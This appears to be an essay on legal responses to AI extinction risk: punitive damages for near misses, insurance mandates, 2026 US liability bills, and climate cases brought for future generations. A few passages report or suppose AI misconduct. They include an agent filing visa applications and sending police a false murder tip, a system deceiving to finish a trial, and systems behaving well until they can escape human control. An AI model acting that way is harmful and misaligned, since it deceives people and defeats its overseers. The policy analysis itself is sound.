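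The US Constitution limits punitive damages, even when a statute authorizes them. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a man had bought a new car without knowing that the company had repainted it. He lost $4,000, and the Alabama courts awarded him $2 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court found this 500-to-1 ratio grossly excessive. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation and said that few awards well above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional.

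The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in Weil's clinical trial is 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the participants would receive a total of $90 million in punitive damages instead of $2 billion. An award of $830 billion at 9 to 1 would require the plaintiffs to have suffered more than $92 billion of harm, and no insurer would cover a near miss that large.

The Court does allow exceptions. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm if it had succeeded. This is the closest the Court has come to Weil's idea of charging defendants for harm that didn't happen.

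*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is probably the hardest case for Weil to answer. An Oregon jury awarded a smoker's widow $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jurors to think of all the other smokers in the state. The Supreme Court held that a jury may consider the danger to other people when judging how badly a company behaved, but may not punish the company for harming people who aren't parties to the case. It added that "potential harm" in cases like *TXO* means potential harm to the plaintiff.

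Almost none of the people at risk in Weil's example are plaintiffs. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing the 100 clinical trial participants who sue is worth only $1,000. The rest of the $83 billion award is for risks to people who aren't suing. If later births also count, at a 1% discount rate, more than half of the resulting award is for people who might never exist.

Weil suggests that a statute could address much of the Court's concern about fairness by warning companies in advance. But the rule about other victims would still apply. Congress might avoid it by replacing the punitive damages with a fine payable to the government, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

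### When no warning comes

Weil's plan depends on warnings, which are harms related to the catastrophe but small enough that someone can still sue. He acknowledges that punitive damages will not deter developers enough if they expect few warnings. He calculates that with 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm up to 1,000 times the maximum insurable loss. At today's limit of $10 billion, that is $10 trillion, or a million deaths. Covering extinction would require about 8.2 million warnings for every extinction, or 21 million if later births count at 1%.

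A capable system might give no warning. The system in the clinical trial gets caught because its goal is to finish the trial. A system with larger aims and a better understanding of its situation could behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Filan worries that the most dangerous systems will either do nothing wrong or avoid being caught when they do.

Weil thinks this is too pessimistic. Some systems will have narrow or short-term aims, and others may act too early because they expect their developers to retrain them. A failed takeover attempt would count as a near miss. He also points out that developers will take precautions if they expect to be sued after a near miss, even if they have never lost a lawsuit. Ideally, no case will ever reach court.

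Recent incidents show that a warning sign doesn't always lead to a lawsuit. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that one of Anthropic's AI agents started filling in US visa applications and sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder. The applications were incomplete, so nobody processed them, and the police system marked the tip as spam. An agent that invents evidence in a murder case is worrying, but it is hard to see who could sue or for how much.

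Anthropic told the governments concerned months later, apparently because it had only just found the incidents in its records. A developer that faced an award of $830 billion would have much less reason to search its records carefully. Weil's scheme would therefore need a strict duty to report incidents and inspectors who could check compliance.

Developers might also prevent the small harms without reducing the large risk. Suppose a company builds a filter that catches clumsy deception, cutting the chance of a lawsuit from one in ten to one in a hundred. The risk of extinction stays the same, but the company's expected payment falls from $83 billion to $8.3 billion. To restore the original incentive, the award would have to rise to $8.3 trillion, which no company could pay.

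Weil answers this objection by making awards largest where the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. The jury would then have to judge how the risk of the small harm relates to the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Can a jury estimate the risk?

AI researchers disagree so widely about the risk of extinction that each side in a lawsuit could find a qualified expert to support its position. If the jury put the risk at one in ten million instead of one in a million, the award in the earlier example would fall from $830 billion to $92 billion.

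Weil replies that juries already put figures on pain and suffering after hearing rival experts. He also argues that a jury has an easier task than a regulator, because the jury considers one system that has already failed in a particular way, whereas the regulator has to judge the system before its release. His third reply is that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of how large that risk is, even if it is unstated.

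He also thinks errors do little damage if they average out, since developers respond to the award they expect. But errors don't average out when companies can't pay the larger awards. Suppose half of all juries award nothing and the other half award $1.66 trillion, twice the correct sum. The average award is the correct $830 billion, but a company that can pay only $1 trillion will pay $500 billion on average.

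The economist Robin Hanson proposed giving juries less discretion. Under his formula, the more warning signs on a checklist an AI system shows, the higher the punitive damages. Weil calls the formula arbitrary because it weights every sign equally and many are matters of degree. He would welcome a better formula, and lawmakers could require juries to use it.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. In a 2024 reply to their article, Weil objects that regulators know less than the companies and can require only precautions that already exist. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new precautions, or to wait six months for better tools. This is an advantage over regulation, but only for companies that believe the danger exists and expect to be caught.

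### The state as insurer

Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance before they train or release powerful systems, because some developers dismiss the danger. More dangerous systems would need more coverage. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover it, or find investors to put up the money instead, couldn't go ahead.

An insurer is more cautious than an optimistic founder, but it never pays more than the policy limit and would pay nothing after extinction. It would care about extinction risk only because near misses could lead to large awards. Some states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so a policy there wouldn't cover the awards Weil relies on.

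Cristian Trout proposes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that the government insure AI developers, who would have to buy cover at a price based on the risk. The government would set the price by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, and pay them through a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. Trout would spend the fees on safety research, matching what developers contribute to the projects they find most useful.

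The developer in Weil's example would pay $83 billion at release, whether or not anyone is later hurt. Paying up front removes the need for warnings, juries and a ten-fold multiplier. It also avoids the Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages, because nobody has to win a lawsuit.

For extinction, though, the government could never pay a claim, so the premium is effectively a tax equal to the probability multiplied by the loss, like the illustrative charge based on the social cost of carbon. Including later births would raise it to $213 billion at a 1% discount rate. Trout offers a more careful way to choose the probability, but it relies on experts, who can be wrong even when they answer honestly.

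Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear plant operators have to insure themselves up to a limit, and the public bears most of the risk above it. Weil rejects this as a model for AI because it removes the incentive to prevent the largest accidents. He argues that regulation can prevent such accidents at nuclear plants because engineers know how to make a plant safe, but that no regulator could write equivalent rules for AI.

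### Lawsuits that increase the danger

Liability can also discourage people from reducing a risk. The US Forest Service sometimes sets small fires to clear dead wood that would feed a larger one. It is more likely to be liable if one of these fires escapes than if it makes a mistake while fighting a natural fire. *Litigating Catastrophe*, a student note in the *California Law Review*, argues that this discourages the service from setting small fires and so makes large ones worse. Studies of private landowners support part of the argument, since stricter liability led to fewer deliberate fires, though also to fewer escapes.

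According to the note, lawsuits are most likely to reduce a catastrophic risk when no regulation addresses it, when the defendant created the risk instead of trying to reduce it, and when the case concerns the underlying cause. A suit against a careless AI developer seems to meet all three conditions, at least while the United States has little binding regulation of AI.

AI developers create the danger and also do much of the work to reduce it. Some of the 2026 break-ins happened while companies were testing what their models could do. If a court treats an accident during a safety test like an accident during a commercial release, a company can lower its legal risk by testing less. Lawmakers could lower the damages for accidents during properly contained tests, although developers would then try to describe everything as a test.

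### The American proposals of 2026

In autumn 2026, liability had unusually broad support in Washington. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, prefer existing liability law to new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On 9 October a new White House task force ordered companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage.

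Existing law may not be enough. The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own, and courts have rarely had to decide whether the developer or the customer is responsible. Weil warned that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, and that "no one could be liable under current law".

Several members of Congress want to close that gap.

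- Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. It would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and would make it easier for third parties to sue, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, with both civil and criminal penalties, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.
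- An earlier Senate draft would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers while overriding state AI regulations, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

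The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) is aimed more directly at catastrophes. It would make the few companies that build the most advanced models strictly liable for all catastrophic harm those models cause, and would bar the defense that a model acted on its own. But this liability begins only after a catastrophe has happened. It could deter a disaster that a company can survive and pay for, but it wouldn't cover a near miss like the clinical trial, and no one could enforce it after an extinction.

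As reported, none of these bills would make a developer liable for a catastrophe that almost happened. Strict liability would still help Weil's plan, because plaintiffs have to win before they can ask for punitive damages. His *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (October 2026) calls for three legal changes to make AI companies liable for catastrophic risks as well as for their systems' conduct.

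Insurers are pulling back from AI. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies warns that this could hold the technology back, and proposes four policies to rebuild the market. He wants insurance to speed up the adoption of AI, whereas Weil wants it to stop developers who can't show that their systems are safe. If no insurer will sell the cover, a law requiring it would block safe systems along with dangerous ones.

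A larger insurance market would still leave out people who never exist. The CLAIM Act would also leave them out, because it lets people sue only over harm they have suffered. Lawyers who represent future generations have mostly sued governments instead.

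## Court rulings on future generations and their use against AI risk

People can sue a government over a danger before anyone gets hurt, whereas a damages claim against a developer has to wait for an injury. They can argue that the state is already breaking a legal duty by allowing the danger, and ask a judge to order it to act. Since the 1990s, courts in several countries have accepted such arguments about forests and the climate, and a few have said that later generations have rights. Whether these rulings could help against AI risk depends on whom the judges protected and why.

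### Children who sued for the unborn

In 1990, Filipino children, their parents and an environmental organization sued the government over logging. According to their complaint, the country had 16 million hectares of rainforest 25 years earlier, and only 850,000 hectares of virgin forest were left. The government had licensed companies to log 3.89 million hectares. The children wanted it to cancel every licence, and said they represented "generations yet unborn" as well as their own.

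In *Oposa vs. Factoran* (1993), the Supreme Court of the Philippines reinstated a case that a trial judge had dismissed, and held that the children who brought it could sue on behalf of succeeding generations. It reasoned that each generation has a responsibility to preserve nature for the next, and that children who defend their own right to a healthy environment also carry out that responsibility. The court did not cancel the timber licences the children had challenged. It said they could add the licence holders as defendants, but the case never came to trial.

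The legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan argues in *The end of cute* (2015) that including the unborn made no difference, because the court would have ruled the same way if the children had relied only on their own rights. Rules the court issued in 2010 let any Filipino citizen bring an environmental case for later generations, but a living person still has to bring it and the judge applies the same law. In 2015 the court considered a case brought in the name of marine mammals threatened by oil exploration. It saw no need to give the animals standing, the legal entitlement to bring a claim, because people could sue instead.

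Gatmaytan accepts that future generations would matter if claimants asked for more on their behalf. Extinction risk can produce such a case. In the earlier example of a 1.5% risk, delaying an AI release was worthwhile only if people born later also counted. A judge who counted them could therefore order a delay that a judge considering only the living would refuse.

Twenty-five Colombians aged 7 to 25 won a case against their government over deforestation in the Amazon. In *STC4360-2018* (2018), the Supreme Court of Colombia held that future generations have environmental rights that limit what people alive today may do. It also recognized the Amazon as a "subject of rights". But the court counted the claimants among the future generations. It relied on temperature forecasts for 2041 and 2071, when the claimants would be between 30 and 78, so it could have reached the same result without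 considering people not yet born.

The court gave the government four months to produce a plan against deforestation and five months to draw up an "intergenerational pact" for the Amazon. By January 2019 both deadlines had passed, according to ESCR-Net's *STC 4360-2018*. Officials had held five workshops, and the president had assigned tasks to various agencies. In 2026 a new government revoked a ban on large-scale mining and oil extraction in the region, as Delfino (2026) reported in *Megaminería y petróleo en la Amazonía colombiana*. The ban was separate from the court's orders, but its revocation suggests that legal rights for a forest don't stop a new government from changing policy.

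### The later years of living people

Germany's 2019 climate law required the country to cut emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 and to reach climate neutrality by 2050, but it set no yearly limits after 2030. Minors and adults, including some who lived in Bangladesh and Nepal, filed complaints with the constitutional court, as the law professor Gerd Winter notes.

The Federal Constitutional Court of Germany (2021) found part of the country's climate law unconstitutional because it left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. The court was protecting the future freedom of people who were already alive. If Germany could emit only 7 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide, for example, and the law allowed 6 billion of them before 2030, a girl who was 15 in 2021 would spend most of her adult life under severe restrictions on travel, heating and anything else that causes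 emissions.

The court also said that "objective legal requirements" oblige the state to protect future generations. In German law, this means that the state has a duty even though no unborn person has a matching right. Such a duty resembles the idea of a loss without a victim, and it suits the argument about extinction better than a right does, because a right needs someone to hold it. But the court did not find that the government had broken its duty to protect life and health. It could have done so only if the state had taken no precautions, or had taken measures that were plainly unsuitable or fell far short of the goal.

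Three months after the decision, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65%, added a target of 88% for 2040, and brought the deadline for climate neutrality forward to 2045, according to International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)*. Some of the original complainants have since joined environmental groups and 55,000 citizens in a new lawsuit over a 2024 amendment, which they argue weakened the law too much.

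South Korea's Constitutional Court reached a similar conclusion in August 2024. The claimants included teenage activists, young children and one who was still a foetus when the case began. The court held that the country's climate law failed to protect their environmental rights because it had no emissions targets for 2031 to 2049, which pushed too much of the burden into the future. The court left the 2030 target in place and gave the legislature until the end of February 2026 to amend the law.

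### Two international opinions

In 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights answered questions from Chile and Colombia about climate change. It recognized a right to a healthy climate and said that present and future generations hold part of that right collectively.

Later that year the International Court of Justice gave its own opinion at the request of the UN General Assembly. It treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting the rules that already bind states, but did not give future people rights. Neither opinion is binding, though national judges may follow them.

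The six decisions protect later generations in different ways. Some judges say that future people have rights. Others say that the state owes living people protection that extends to the later part of their lives. The International Court of Justice uses fairness between generations only to interpret other law.

| Decision | Basis for protecting the future | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 1993 | Living children could also sue for later generations | No licences cancelled |
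| Colombia, 2018 | Rights of future generations, including the living claimants | Missed deadlines |
| Germany, 2021 | Living complainants' future freedom | Stricter targets within three months |
| South Korea, 2024 | The state's duty to protect living claimants | A deadline for new targets |
| Inter-American Court, 2025 | A collective right of present and future generations | Advisory only |
| International Court of Justice, 2025 | Fairness between generations as a guide to interpretation | Advisory only |

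Only the Colombian and Inter-American courts clearly gave rights to future generations, though the Philippine court came close. None of the three had to choose between the interests of future and living people. The German ruling, which had the clearest effect on legislation, relied on the rights of people already alive.

### Claims that failed or are still undecided

In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young Americans sued the federal government in 2015 for promoting fossil fuels. The climate scientist James Hansen joined them as guardian for future generations. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that at least some of the young people had suffered real harm and that government policy had contributed to it. But it held, by two votes to one, that they lacked standing because no court could order the national plan they wanted to phase out fossil fuel emissions. The majority thought only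 Congress and the president could make such a plan. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

A Canadian trial may soon provide a different answer. In October 2019, 15 people aged 10 to 19 sued the federal government over its inadequate action on emissions (Savard 2026, *La Rose Heads to Trial*). They alleged that climate change would disproportionately burden children and future generations (Climate Litigation Database, *La Rose v. His Majesty the King*).

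The Federal Court dismissed the case in 2020. Three years later an appeal court revived only the claim that government policy threatens the plaintiffs' own rights to life, liberty and security, Yadav (2026) reported in *Canada's first federal youth-led climate trial begins in Federal Court*. The appeal court did not revive a separate claim that the government holds natural resources in trust for the public. One of the appeal judges wrote of the revived claim, "The argument is novel, but it is not doomed to fail." The trial court has to decide whether the constitution ever requires the government to protect people as well as refrain from harming them.

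The trial opened in Vancouver on 26 October 2026. One plaintiff, Kira Young, described how her family fled the 2023 wildfires near Yellowknife. After four weeks of witnesses, the court adjourned until closing arguments in February 2027. Klein (2026), in *La Rose v His Majesty the King*, expects a decision later that year.

The government argues that Canada is too small to have much effect on the climate, and that politicians should decide climate policy. Klein, who supports the plaintiffs, asks how this can satisfy people too young to vote. That was a good reply in 2019, but the plaintiffs are now about 17 to 26 and nearly all of them can vote. The question still applies to the people of 2126, who will never get a vote on what Canada does today.

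### A claim about AI

Suppose a 15-year-old American girl sues her government in 2027 because it lets companies release AI systems without showing that the systems are very unlikely to cause human extinction. A boy of the same age brings a similar case in Germany. Both claim their governments have failed to protect their lives, and both say they also represent everyone who would otherwise be born after them.

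To establish standing to sue, the American girl can point to the risk of her own death. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group sue over a rule that gave its members roughly a 1-in-200,000 lifetime chance of skin cancer. The 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers is 10,000 times as high, but it covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and it rests on opinion, while the cancer estimate came from medical data. Everyone else alive faces the same risk of extinction, but American courts can accept a widely shared harm if it is concrete enough.

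The German boy's position is at least as good. Germany's constitutional court has said that a future harm can already violate someone's rights, especially when events can't be corrected once they are under way, which describes extinction well. In Colombia the same claim could fail immediately, because the procedure the young claimants used there requires proof that a violation is more than hypothetical.

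Adding unborn people as claimants would gain neither teenager anything at this stage, because any living person at risk can bring the case.

**Causation.** The American girl has a serious problem because companies, not the government, build the AI systems. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Constitution generally doesn't oblige the state to protect people from private violence. She would therefore have to show that the government helped create the danger, for example by funding or buying the systems. Germany's constitution requires the state to protect life, so the boy can base his claim on the state's failure to act.

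The German government, however, could argue, as Canada did, that it is too small to make much difference. The leading AI developers are mostly American and Chinese, so a German rule might change the worldwide risk very little. The American government couldn't plausibly say that, but it could argue that a foreign company would soon release a similar system anyway. If that system were equally dangerous, stopping the American one would only delay the risk. Courts therefore seem most open to such claims in countries with the least control over the danger.

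Climate plaintiffs can show a judge temperature records, burned towns and forecasts that scientists have tested against past weather. Claimants in an AI case would be arguing about something that has never happened, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is. They would need to persuade a judge that the risk is real and that the state's response is unlawful, though they wouldn't have to show that extinction is likely.

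Under the German test, that second part may be harder than the first. If the state had taken no precautions, the boy could win without an exact probability. But European Union law already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The government could say it has taken precautions, and the boy would have to show that they were plainly unsuitable or fell far short of protecting his life.

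His argument about future freedom may be better. Suppose the law lets a company publish the full workings of a powerful AI system, so that anyone can copy it and nobody can recall the copies. If the system turns out to be dangerous in 2032, the state may have to monitor everyone's computers to prevent its use. The boy could argue that permissive rules today will take away his privacy when he is 20, much as generous emissions limits reduced the climate complainants' future freedom. He would still have to show that such restrictions are likely, without evidence as measurable as a remaining carbon budget.

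**Remedy.** If the American girl asks the court to design a safety regime for AI, she will probably lose for the same reason as the *Juliana* plaintiffs. Florentino Feliciano, one of the Philippine judges in *Oposa*, agreed with the result but thought a right to a healthy ecology was too broad to enforce and that claimants should identify a more specific right. A "right to safe AI" would be just as broad.

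The German and Korean courts avoided this difficulty by identifying a gap in the law and telling legislators to fill it by a certain date. A court could likewise order a legislature to set a maximum acceptable extinction risk and specify how developers must show they meet it. The legislature would still choose the number, which depends partly on whether later births count. A judge could require legislators to say whether they had considered those births without making the choice for them.

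Even a successful claim might be decided too late. The Canadian plaintiffs will have waited about eight years for a first judgment on the merits, which either side could then appeal. On the same timetable, an AI case filed in 2027 would get its first judgment on the merits around 2035.

### Does a right to a liveable world include a right to be born?

The German court left open whether the constitution contains a "right to a humane future", according to a brief by the Ecologic Institute. The Colombian court said that the unborn deserve the same environmental conditions we have. Rights like these concern how well people live if they exist. A child has a right to education once she is born, but that right doesn't oblige anyone to conceive her.

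A court that protected future people only through their right to a liveable world could order a government to prevent severe climate damage but not extinction, even though extinction is the larger loss. Suppose a government can either leave the people of 2126 with a badly damaged climate or let humanity die out painlessly before then. The damaged climate would violate their right, but extinction would not, because nobody would be left to live in an unliveable world.

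The non-identity problem makes it hard to say that a particular person in 2126 is worse off because of our climate policy, but judges can avoid the problem by setting a minimum standard for whoever exists. They can't use that standard to decide whether anyone should exist. A right to be born would settle that question, but it would also give every possible child a claim against people who choose not to be parents.

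The Inter-American Court went beyond individual rights when it said that international law absolutely prohibits human conduct that could irreversibly damage the ecosystems on which life depends. That rule might cover a nuclear war, but it would not clearly cover an AI system that killed every human and left the forests and oceans intact.

I think the best legal basis for a claim about extinction is the survival of a community. The Philippine court described the right to a healthy ecology as a matter of "self-preservation and self-perpetuation". In *Juliana*, the dissenting judge, Josephine Staton, argued that the US Constitution does not allow the government to bring about the nation's destruction. She compared the government's conduct to shutting down the country's only defences while an asteroid approached.

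A court could accept Staton's argument without imagining unborn claimants. But Staton was outvoted, and the argument, like Johann Frick's view that humanity is valuable for its own sake, gives a judge no way to account for how many people would never be born.

### Making endangerment a crime

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed in 2017 that international law should recognize a new crime, postericide. People would commit it if they intentionally or recklessly engaged in systematic conduct that could bring humanity close to extinction. Like drunk driving, it would be a crime even if nothing went wrong, so a prosecutor could act before a catastrophe. The prosecutor would also not need to prove that anyone unborn was a victim.

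An AI executive who privately puts the chance of extinction at 10% and releases a system anyway is an obvious candidate for prosecution. One who releases an identical system but sincerely believes the risk is zero is not reckless. The law could therefore discourage executives from estimating the risk or writing their estimates down. A defendant could also argue that a less careful rival would have released something worse, and the court would have to decide whether that justified the risk.

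The International Criminal Court tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its members would have to add postericide to that list before the court could try anyone for it. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, are not members. Since postericide is only a proposed crime, there is no evidence on whether outlawing it would deter anyone.

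### Officials who speak for later generations

Governments can also appoint someone to represent future people before a decision is made. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations, who could delay a bill by asking for time to study it. When his term ended in 2006, parliament didn't appoint a successor. Hungary elected its first commissioner in 2008 and reduced the post to that of a deputy ombudsman a few years later.

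The Welsh commissioner has lasted longer. A 2015 law requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and the commissioner advises them and reviews their work. The public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations, but can decline if they give a good reason.

The best-known test was a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it, and in 2019 the Welsh first minister rejected it against a planning inspector's advice. This may show that the office has influence, but the first minister said he would have refused because of the cost alone, so he might have made the same decision without a commissioner.

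Citizens have struggled to enforce the Welsh law. When campaigners tried to use it in 2019 to stop a school closure, a High Court judge refused to let the claim proceed and described the law's main duty as deliberately vague and aspirational. The commissioner's remit covers only Welsh public bodies. An official with the same powers over AI could ask a regulator to publish its estimate of extinction risk and explain how much weight it gave to people born later, but couldn't stop a developer from releasing a system.
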